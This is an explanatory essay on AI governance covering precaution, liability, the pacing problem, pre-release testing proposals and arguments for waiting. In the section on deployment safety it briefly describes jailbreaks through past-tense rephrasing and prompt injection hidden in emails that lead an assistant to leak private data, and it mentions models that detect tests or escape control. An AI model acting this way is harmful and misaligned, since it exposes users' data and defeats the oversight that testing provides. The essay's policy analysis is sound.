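# Whether unpredictable capabilities and rapid change make AI risk harder to govern than the risks of other technologies

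## How technology risks are governed, and what is said to be different about AI

Governments regulate technologies when the people who make and sell them do not bear all the harm those technologies can do. Such rules cover medicines, aircraft, pesticides and power stations. Since the early 2020s, lawmakers have also been writing them for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering chemistry questions. Many researchers and officials think AI is harder to govern than the earlier technologies because nobody can say in advance what a new model will be able to do, and because models improve and spread faster than legislatures write laws. Others who study regulation reply that regulators have faced both problems before.

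The argument is mostly about the capabilities of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A *capability* is something a model can do when someone prompts and equips it properly, even if no one has noticed it yet.

### Four ways to govern a new technology

The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, sort the tools for governing an emerging technology into risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. Risk analysis and precaution apply before harm occurs (*ex ante*), and liability and resilience apply afterward (*ex post*).

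Most regulatory agencies routinely analyze risk. Officials estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, then require measures that reduce it to an acceptable level. For a new cleaning agent, for example, toxicologists test it on cells and animals, compare its structure with those of known chemicals, estimate how much of it will reach people, and set limits. Where data are missing, the estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Marchant and Stevens cite risk estimates for furans and dioxins, two families of toxic compounds, that differ 1,600-fold despite being based on the same experiments. Comparisons with older products can also fail. Models that predict toxicity from chemical structure do not work for most nanomaterials, because their toxicity also depends on size and surface.

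Under precaution, a technology cannot be used until someone has shown that it is safe enough. For example, a pharmacy cannot sell a new medicine until its maker has tested it in trials. Marchant and Stevens would reserve the strictest precaution for work such as altering the H5N1 influenza virus to make it more contagious, where a single escape could be catastrophic and irreversible.

Liability lets a technology go ahead and makes whoever causes harm pay for it. After a crash involving a self-driving car, a court can compensate the injured, and the prospect of paying encourages manufacturers to build safer cars. But the injured have to prove who caused the harm. Someone whose lungs were damaged by carbon nanotubes would need to identify one manufacturer among many and produce human studies that did not exist when Marchant and Stevens wrote. They might have to do this decades after the exposure,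 when the company might no longer exist.

Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. When a storm hits a town, a resilient electricity network keeps the power on for most households and quickly restores it to the rest. Engineers prepare spare lines and repair crews beforehand, without having to predict which trees will fall.

Marchant and Stevens chose AI as their example of a technology best suited to resilience. In 2017 they judged the danger from superintelligent machines too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. They also wrote that the case for acting beforehand is much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Much of today's dispute is about whether AI now poses such risks, and some of its capabilities may. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of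 the evidence by more than 100 experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known ones. Under the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. The strong version comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if no causal link has been established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever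 wants to carry on the activity.

Almost nobody objects to the weak form of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, compares to buying a smoke detector. He objects that the strong form rules out every course of action, including doing nothing. If a government bans nuclear power for fear of an accident, utilities burn more coal, and if a regulator holds a drug back for further tests, some patients die who would have lived. Because every option could cause some harm, a rule against possible harms gives no way to choose between them.

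Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the shifted burden of proof on the practical ground that it requires firms to research the risks of their own products. This defence has some force for AI, because developers know far more than outsiders about what went into a model and how it performed in internal tests. It does not answer Sunstein's point about forgone benefits.

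Philosophers have tried to say when strong caution is rational. One candidate is the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose option A yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while option B yields 15 and 5. Maximin picks A, passing up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That looks foolish unless an outcome of 5 would be disastrous. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore confines the rule to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can give reliable probabilities, the choosers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options include an outcome they could not accept, and the threat is realistic. For AI, the condition about gains is probably the most problematic. People who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about those gains, so the argument for maximin does not apply to them.

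### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Precaution and resilience differ over when to act, and David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the standard explanation of why timing is hard. Early on, people can still change a technology easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The slowness is largely political, because by then companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and will defend it.

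Collingridge still saw ways to control technology, including keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies that perform tolerably even when their designers have made errors. The record since 1980 is also better than his dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, either of which can be strong while the other is weak. A new engine may emit familiar pollutants, for example, and regulators have handled such cases fairly well. They have struggled far more when scientists discovered a new *way* of causing harm, which is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology, according to the article. Another difficult group is "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different activities, and the article includes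 AI in this group.

The *pacing problem* is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The law professor Gary Marchant named it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). He attributed it to legislators writing statutes as if circumstances would not change, and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act show how this can go wrong even when the subject changes slowly. Congress tied graduated penalties to the ozone standard of the day, although the same statute required the regulator to review that standard every five years. When the regulator changed the standard in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed.

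Adam Thierer suggests in The Bridge (2018) that innovators may see the gap as a "pacing benefit", because it keeps outdated rules from holding back useful products. Thierer still wants some oversight through *soft law*, meaning guidelines, industry standards and other measures that courts cannot directly enforce. Marchant also favours soft law for AI, but the evidence for it is mixed. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) reports that about two-thirds of 634 AI soft-law programmes had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised.

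### How a frontier model reaches the world

How well either complaint fits AI depends on how developers build a frontier model and what happens to it afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In *pre-training*, they run the data through a neural network and repeatedly adjust its *weights*, the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *post-training*, they train the model on selected examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and test it between rounds until it meets their specification. They also test for dangerous capabilities. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it browse the web or operate a computer.

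The company may use the finished system internally before releasing it. It can provide access through a website or programming interface that it controls, or publish an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download and which the developer cannot recall. A model's abilities can keep changing after release, as developers continue to fine-tune it and connect it to new data and tools. Allowing a model more computing time before it answers can also improve its performance on hard problems without another pre-training run.

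AI progress can be dated by when a model can first do something (capability), when people outside the company get access to it (release), or when people put it to use (diffusion), and these dates can be far apart. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Instagram took two and a half years, as Tekla Emborg notes in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). Yet in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite that figure in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, to argue that access spreads much faster than use.

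The relevant timescale depends on the harm. Job losses should follow the pace of adoption, since employers have to reorganise work before they can do without workers. A terrorist looking for help with a pathogen needs only access to a model, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms offers no protection. A model that misbehaves inside its developer's own computers could do damage before release.

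### Unpredictability and speed

People who call AI ungovernable often conflate two claims. One is that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and that pre-release tests do not reliably show how it will behave in use. The other is that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while a major law usually takes years.

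Rapid change and unpredictability are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. Fast change can be regular enough to plan for, as it was for decades in computer chips, where manufacturers scheduled products around a known rate of improvement. The safety report cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, agents would handle tasks some 35 times as complex by the end of a three-year legislative process. That growth is alarming, but a drafter who trusted the estimate could account for it in the bill. The rate may not hold, however. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier pace. Even a steady trend in one measure does not show which particular skills will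 come with it.

Technologies that change slowly can also surprise everyone. Chlorofluorocarbons were familiar industrial chemicals, used on a huge scale, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys stratospheric ozone. Regulators had missed the danger because they did not know what to look for, not because the technology was changing too fast for them.

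Unpredictable capabilities and rapid change call for different remedies. Better forecasting does little for a legislature that needs four years to pass a bill it already knows it wants, and a quick legislature still has to know what to forbid. If AI has both problems, each makes the other worse, because regulators have to learn by observing AI systems, and those systems change before the regulators have finished.

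### What "harder to govern" could mean

One meaning of "harder to govern" is that mistakes do more harm. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a regulator can take a bad drug off the market. A few models also underlie applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors, so a single fault can appear in all of them at once. Excessive caution also does harm, by delaying treatments and products or preventing them altogether.

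Another claimed difference is that AI leaves less time to correct mistakes. Emborg sees two ways to regain that time, which are to speed up oversight or to slow development and deployment. Emborg also observes that slowing AI down meets opposition from both politicians and industry.

Rules may also fail to cover the systems they are meant to govern. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so a highly capable system can fall below the threshold if its developers get their gains from computation at the time of use instead. Older laws can also fit new technologies poorly. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, use "regulatory debt" for what builds up when governments stretch statutes written for other industries to cover new technologies.

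How AI compares with other technologies may depend on the stage of a model's life. In the 1970s many people thought nuclear power was unmanageable, but its regulators had the advantage of dealing with a small number of sites run by technically competent operators. Frontier AI looks somewhat similar before release, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and few companies can do it. Once the weights are public, regulating the model is more like regulating firearms, because the danger is spread across a great many users and depends on what they intend.

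Four positions have formed around these questions:

- Advocates of control before release want governments to require testing, and perhaps permission, before a developer puts out a frontier model, because of the *evidence dilemma*: acting now means acting on thin evidence, but better evidence may come too late.
- Advocates of waiting hold that early rules rest on guesses and are hard to repeal, so that delay has *option value*, the benefit of keeping a costly choice open until more is known.
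- Those who see AI as a normal technology, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect it to diffuse slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and would rely chiefly on resilience against the worst risks.
- Advocates of revisable rules expect lawmakers to get things wrong and therefore want *planned adaptation*, in which a rule carries a schedule and a source of evidence for its own revision.

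## The case for controlling AI models before release

Most software goes on sale without anyone's permission. If it does harm, governments respond afterwards with lawsuits, fines and orders to fix the product. Advocates of control before release think this approach will not work for frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasons at length. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such rules would cover, as well as academics, think-tank researchers and lawyers.

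The argument concerns general-purpose models that could threaten public safety on a large scale, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. It does not cover specialised models, even dangerous ones. A company that builds a model to find toxic molecules can foresee that it will find some, and ordinary law can hold that company responsible.

### Three problems that make each other worse

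The *unexpected capabilities problem* is that a model may be able to do dangerous things that its developer neither predicted nor noticed. As developers add computing power and data, a language model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues cite the examples of modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how sudden these gains are. The problem would remain even if they were gradual, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything people might use it for, and users keep finding new abilities after release. They discovered, for example, that telling a language model to reason step by step made it much better at hard problems. Customers can also add more abilities by training a released model further or giving it new tools.

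The *deployment safety problem* is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around the refusals. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can work. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send them the user's private data. Harmful requests often look innocent. A model that can write a company's newsletter can also write propaganda, and it may be unable to distinguish the two requests.

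The *proliferation problem* is that dangerous capabilities can spread quickly beyond the company that first built them. Running a frontier model costs much less than training one, so far more people can misuse a model than could build it. They can obtain it through open release, theft or imitation. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on public websites.

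A regulator could probably cope with any one of these problems alone. If a model had unpredictable capabilities but stayed under its developer's control, the company could withdraw it as soon as someone found a dangerous use for it. Even if models spread freely after release, developers could identify the dangerous ones beforehand and withhold them, provided their capabilities were predictable.

These problems are much worse together. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but only when prompted in a way that nobody at the company has tried. The company has trained the model to refuse the dangerous requests it knew about, but not this one. Eight months later a user finds the technique and posts it online. By then thousands of people have copies, some of them criminals or hostile governments beyond the reach of any court. The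 company cannot recall the model, and fining it would not remove the copies. The threat of a lawsuit might have made the company more careful, but mainly about harms it could foresee.

This reasoning fully applies only to models whose weights are public or stolen. A company that provides access through its own website can still tighten safeguards or shut the model down, so watching for harm and then reacting is less reckless. Anderljung and colleagues accept this, and recommend that developers keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. But thieves can take a model before release, and rivals often catch up. In 2023, other developers commonly matched a newly announced result within one to two years.

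### What control before release would involve

Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, and release it only on terms that match the risk:

- If a severe risk is extremely unlikely, even allowing for later improvements to the model, the developer can release it without special restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer can release it while limiting who gets the weights and monitoring it for perhaps a year.
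- If some uses are dangerous and others valuable, as with a model that could help design both vaccines and pathogens that evade them, the developer adds safeguards such as identity checks on customers.
- If nobody can make the model safe enough, the developer does not release it, and should consider deleting it.

The scheme is less cautious than the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, since a developer that cannot prove a model safe may still be allowed to release it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that requiring a government licence for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They would reserve licences for the most dangerous activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. If licensing became necessary, it might have to cover development as well as release, because companies use models internally before selling them.

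They warned that the plan's licences could concentrate power in the few companies that hold them, and that regulators who depend on those companies for expertise could come to serve the companies' interests. The plan also assumes that training a dangerous model will stay expensive. If millions of people could afford to do it, governments would have to put more effort into regulating how models are used and defending against attacks.

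### The evidence dilemma

Someone who accepts this argument still has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to justify controls. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

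Evidence about the risks of AI models emerges slowly for several reasons. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Developers withhold much of what they know about their training data and internal tests, and competition gives them reason to release a model before they have studied it fully. Some faults appear only when a model is in use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

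The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma in that waiting may let too many interests come to depend on the technology. With AI, waiting is also dangerous because the first clear evidence of a capability could be a catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues take no position on what governments should do. To argue from the dilemma to control before release, advocates must also assume that mistakenly waiting would do more harm than mistakenly acting. That is plausible for engineered pathogens but much less so for most other harms from AI, which is why serious proposals cover only a few dangers. Advocates can also point out that mandatory testing produces some of the missing evidence, so acting early may shorten the time governments spend without it.

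*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a related argument. The forecasting group gives the example of early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus and others thought a global disaster too speculative to plan for. It argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as though they were sure of being safe. One could object that plenty of scares come to nothing, and the group itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. The coronavirus example does show that waiting also carries risk, but it doesn't help a government decide which scares to take seriously.

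### Abnormal technology and self-improvement

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson considered in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI differs in kind from earlier inventions. He conceded much to those who see AI as normal. New technologies normally create investment bubbles, displace some workers, and go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, US economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%.

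Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about risk. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarises Thompson as arguing that AI is abnormal because its dangers emerge as models improve and are unknown even to the people who build them. Thompson says an abnormal technology compels governments to write "extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products judged too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Thompson never specifies which regulations.

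Developers' ignorance does not by itself set AI apart from other technologies, since the makers of chlorofluorocarbons did not know that their product was destroying the ozone layer. Self-improvement is a more plausible difference. Thompson notes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into more advanced machines. If AI systems can do AI research, each model could help build a better successor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, has estimated a 60% chance of reaching this point by 2028.

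The AI Futures Project has described how AI might speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, which would speed up research further. It expects the companies that build AI to be the first to use it intensively, because they are skilled at using it and face little regulation. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor observe in hospitals and courts would therefore not hold the process back.

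Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees, and says its own model contains no discontinuities, but it argues that progress can be continuous and still be far too fast.

Suppose, for illustration, that a measure of capability doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take about 40 months. The next 32-fold improvement takes about 13 months, and the one after that a little over four. The curve has no sudden break, but a legislature that needed three years to pass a law would keep up fairly well at first and then fall far behind.

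Real progress may not accelerate like this, because research also needs chips and experiments, which may not speed up as much as the thinking does. If it does, checking models at release will be too late, because the most important use of a new model would be inside the company that built it, perhaps months before any customer saw it. This possibility is probably the best reason for oversight to begin during development.

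### From disclosure to a power to block

The most prominent recent call for binding rules comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would have to obey such rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explains why the time for them had come and why it had not come earlier.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or escape human control. But it did not know what form the dangers would take, how to test for them or what would reduce them. A detailed law written then would probably have imposed a lot of pointless work and missed the main risks. Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements left out some of the biggest risks, and requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance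 effort. Statutes are also much harder to change than company policies.

Anthropic therefore supported disclosure first. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and lawmakers could use what they learned to write narrower rules later. The company backed SB 53, a California law of this kind, in 2025, as well as similar measures in New York and Illinois. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic warned that the law's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, might miss some powerful models, and asked that regulators be able to update the rules.

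There was also a political reason. Amodei says few policymakers or companies would then have accepted anything stronger. The record in the states supports this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period up to June 2026, reports that the strictest state bills made little progress, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

Amodei now thinks the risks of AI are clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He compares frontier models to cars, drugs and aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if badly made. He proposes a system like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which qualified outsiders would test frontier models and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Stricter rules, closer to those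 for nuclear materials, might follow if the dangers grew, but Amodei does not want to write them yet.

This argument leaves more room to wait for evidence than the one about proliferation. Amodei accepts that rules written too early would have been bad, and treats disclosure as a way to find out when stricter rules are needed. By that standard, however, the evidence of 2026 supports some parts of the proposal better than others. Mythos Preview showed that AI could be dangerous in cybersecurity. Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind, yet wants binding tests for all of them now. To justify testing for the biological and autonomy risks this early, Amodei has to rely on how severe the harm could be.

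The detailed proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could make any of the other dangers worse

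Developers would publish the results, issue a risk report at least every six months, and report critical incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would see the full version of each risk report and publish a review.

The framework is less like aviation regulation than Amodei suggests in his essay. An aircraft maker needs approval before it can sell a new design. The framework offers lawmakers a range of powers to choose from, and an agency with these powers would mostly act after finding a violation, such as a missing evaluation or a deployed model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Other options would make the agency go to court first, or stop it from acting on its own judgement of the risk. These limits guard against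 political abuse, but they also mean that a dangerous model could reach the public before anyone blocked it. If its weights were public, blocking it afterwards would achieve little.

Anthropic's proposal goes further than the plan that OpenAI, its main competitor, published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release.

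Anthropic's commercial interest in the new rules deserves some weight. It already tests its models under its own policy, so the rules might cost it less than they cost rivals that have done less, and a reputation for safety helps it win customers. But the revenue and spending thresholds exempt small competitors, and the rules would expose Anthropic to fines and blocked releases. The company also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want evaluators whom the developers do not choose or pay, though it doesn't settle whether Amodei is right about the risks.

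### Testing for what nobody foresees

All of these plans face the difficulty that if nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, it is hard for a regulator to know what to test for. Anderljung and colleagues lend this objection some support by quoting an earlier remark by Amodei that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. A laboratory test with a few dozen experts can hardly replace deployment on that scale.

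Advocates answer that regulators can foresee the worst outcomes even if they cannot foresee a model's capabilities. To find out whether a model might be useful to a bioterrorist, testers can give it to people without training in biology and see whether it helps them with the difficult steps, whatever skills it draws on. They can also test whether a model breaks into a well-defended network, and they don't have to predict how it will do so. The list of four dangers is manageable, though Anthropic expects that it may need adjusting over time.

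Testing would also continue after release, because users and new tools can bring out abilities that the first round missed. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months, and another before any large update. They would also like developers to avoid very large steps between models, which would not prevent surprises but would probably make them smaller. A rule could limit how much more computing power a new model uses than the largest one already known to be safe, adjusted for more efficient training methods.

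This answers much of the objection, but only for dangers that someone has thought to name. The controls would miss a harm outside the four areas, and Amodei's experience with Anthropic's fixed list suggests that such omissions are likely. Adding to the list later helps only if someone notices the missing danger in time.

Regulators can also act more easily on a bad test result than on a good one. If a model helps novices through the hard parts of making a pathogen, the regulator has a clear reason to stop it. If it does not, it may be harmless, or the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have detected the test and behaved differently. When the model runs on the developer's own servers, the regulator can reasonably allow release despite this uncertainty and keep testing. For an open-weight model, later tests can warn the public but cannot recall the copies, so the decision has to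 rest almost entirely on what testers found before release.

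## The case for waiting until risks are clearer

Dario Amodei, who now wants binding rules for frontier models, says that a detailed law written in 2023 would probably have missed the main risks. People who favour waiting expect the same of a law written today. They argue that legislators who cannot predict what models will be able to do should wait, because they would be writing rules for dangers they do not yet understand.

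Few of these people want AI to be entirely exempt from the law. They would mostly rely on existing laws, and add new ones when a problem turns up that those laws can't handle.

### Keeping the option to regulate

Will Rinehart, who writes about technology policy for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), takes an argument from finance. A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. A company with a licence to open a copper mine, for example, can wait to see whether the copper price rises. If it digs now and the price falls, it loses the money it spent. The chance to wait is therefore worth something, and the company gives it up when it starts to dig.

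*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues that regulators hold a similar option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. Rinehart therefore thinks the best response to the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law, is often to let the gap widen and see where problems arise. Most people who notice the gap conclude instead that the law should speed up.

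AI companies would still be regulated during the wait. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that relate to AI, and regulators can also use consumer protection law and product recalls. In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, Chisholm (2026) gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline negligent without needing any law about AI. Chisholm thinks judges who decide thousands of real disputes will learn more about AI's harms than a legislature that tries to predict them.

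Lawsuits are a good way to learn about harms that are common, fairly small and easy to trace, but courts cannot learn in this way from a single catastrophe. If an airline's chatbot misleads a passenger, the passenger can sue, and other airlines can fix their chatbots after reading the judgment.

Rinehart addresses catastrophes in one sentence, saying that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But detection only helps if somebody can still act on it, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Detection also depends on testing models and reporting the results, and developers may not do enough of either unless a law requires it. Rinehart's remark therefore seems to support some early rules.

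The comparison with finance is also imperfect because Congress acts more slowly than a company. A mining company can start digging within months of deciding to, but Congress may need years to pass a law after the evidence is clear. If it needs three years, the value of its option to act later is limited to the harm it can still prevent after that time. Agencies can use their existing powers much sooner, so Rinehart's argument is stronger for the harms those powers cover. The delay also hurts companies. Rinehart suggests that Meta supports a federal law on children's apps partly because a single law would be less risky for it than a mixture of state laws and lawsuits.

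### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, starts from the more general principle of *permissionless innovation*, under which people can develop and sell new things without prior approval. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach to policy. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against particular abuses.

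One reason for this default is that the public rarely sees the benefits that regulation prevents. As Chisholm points out, a regulator who approves a drug that kills someone faces hearings and headlines, while nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if another drug had arrived sooner. Regulators therefore have an incentive to be too cautious. Their rules can also protect large companies from small ones. US rules require drone operators to keep their aircraft in sight unless they get a waiver, and Chisholm says Amazon and Alphabet can afford to seek one more easily than a startup can.

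Thierer also thinks that competition sometimes solves a problem before the law does. His example in The Bridge is the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft, which began in the late 1990s and ended in a much weaker settlement. He argues that the rise of rival browsers, Firefox and Chrome, made the case pointless. The dates do not fit this account very well, since the government settled in 2001, before either browser came out. Still, competition eventually did much of what the government had wanted.

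Competition helps less with the dangers that worry people who want AI controlled before release. It lets Microsoft's customers switch from a bad browser, but it doesn't protect people from a weapon that someone else built with an AI model, and it may push developers to test less.

Thierer's principle has an exception for concrete, near-term threats, so much of the disagreement is about which threats qualify. Since Claude Mythos Preview, AI-assisted hacking probably does. Help with biological weapons is a harder case. An unforeseen capability can't qualify, because nobody can describe it concretely until someone has found it, so a government that followed the principle strictly would only respond to such capabilities after they were discovered. Thierer would accept this because he thinks most feared harms never happen.

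The case for waiting has also involved asking Congress to act. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, proposed a moratorium to a group of House members. This is hard to reconcile with Rinehart's argument that regulators should keep the power to act when evidence arrives, because a moratorium takes that power away from any government it covers until it expires or Congress repeals it.

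Supporters of light regulation have recently been on the defensive. In September 2026, the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism*, by Thierer and a colleague, attacked a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Two months later, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono acknowledged that members of the incoming Congress wanted heavier regulation, but hoped the threat of a presidential veto would push them towards lighter rules aimed at the main concerns.

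### Why strong precaution gives no answer

Sunstein also objects to strong precaution, the approach that Thierer opposes. He argues that it rules out every course of action, including regulation, which creates risks of its own.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) discusses a proposal to cut the US limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save more than a hundred lives a year, or as few as five. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic. A government that has to guard against every possible harm can therefore neither keep the old limit nor adopt the new one.

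Sunstein thinks people miss the risks that precautions create because they look at one risk at a time. They feel losses more strongly than gains they never had, and they overlook a rule's indirect effects, a habit he calls "system neglect". People can easily make this mistake with AI, since a rule that keeps a model from hackers may also keep it from engineers who would have used it to find and fix the same flaws.

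Supporters of waiting often use this objection, but it counts equally against inaction. People who consider only the benefits that regulation would delay are being as one-sided as people who consider only the dangers.

Sunstein himself accepts acting on uncertain evidence. He says it is worth spending a lot of money to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence might justify research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. Amodei's move from disclosure laws to binding tests roughly follows this pattern.

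### Option value and irreversible harm

The economics behind Rinehart's argument predates the debate about AI and began as a case for caution about developing natural areas. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently studied irreversible projects. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners normally replaced each uncertain quantity with its average and compared the totals. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for planners who don't mind risk.

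The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the case for waiting with a forest that its owner can preserve or turn into farmland. Clearing the forest is permanent, but an owner who preserves it can still clear it later. Nobody yet knows how valuable the forest's plants and genes will prove. In a slightly simplified version of the example, clearing the forest now brings in 200 in total. Preserving it for good is equally likely to bring in 320, if the plants and genes prove valuable, or 60, if they do not, for an average of 190. On these figures, the owner should clear the forest.

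The owner could also leave the forest standing and decide after learning what it is worth. The owner then gets 320 by keeping the forest if it proves valuable, or 140 by clearing it late if it does not. The average is 230, so waiting has an *option value* of 30, the gain over the best result from deciding immediately.

Waiting has option value only if someone learns something useful in the meantime, such as what the forest is worth. That value also depends on which decision is hard to reverse. In the forest example, waiting means not clearing the land yet, whereas Rinehart uses the same reasoning to argue for delaying regulation.

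Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, showed how the reasoning can favour early regulation. They considered a lake that factories and towns are polluting. At some level of pollution that nobody knows exactly, the trout die out and another species replaces them, so the trout may never return even if the water becomes clean again. If the authorities control the pollution and later learn that the lake was safe, they can relax the controls, but if they wait and the trout disappear, they cannot undo this "sin of omission" by acting later.

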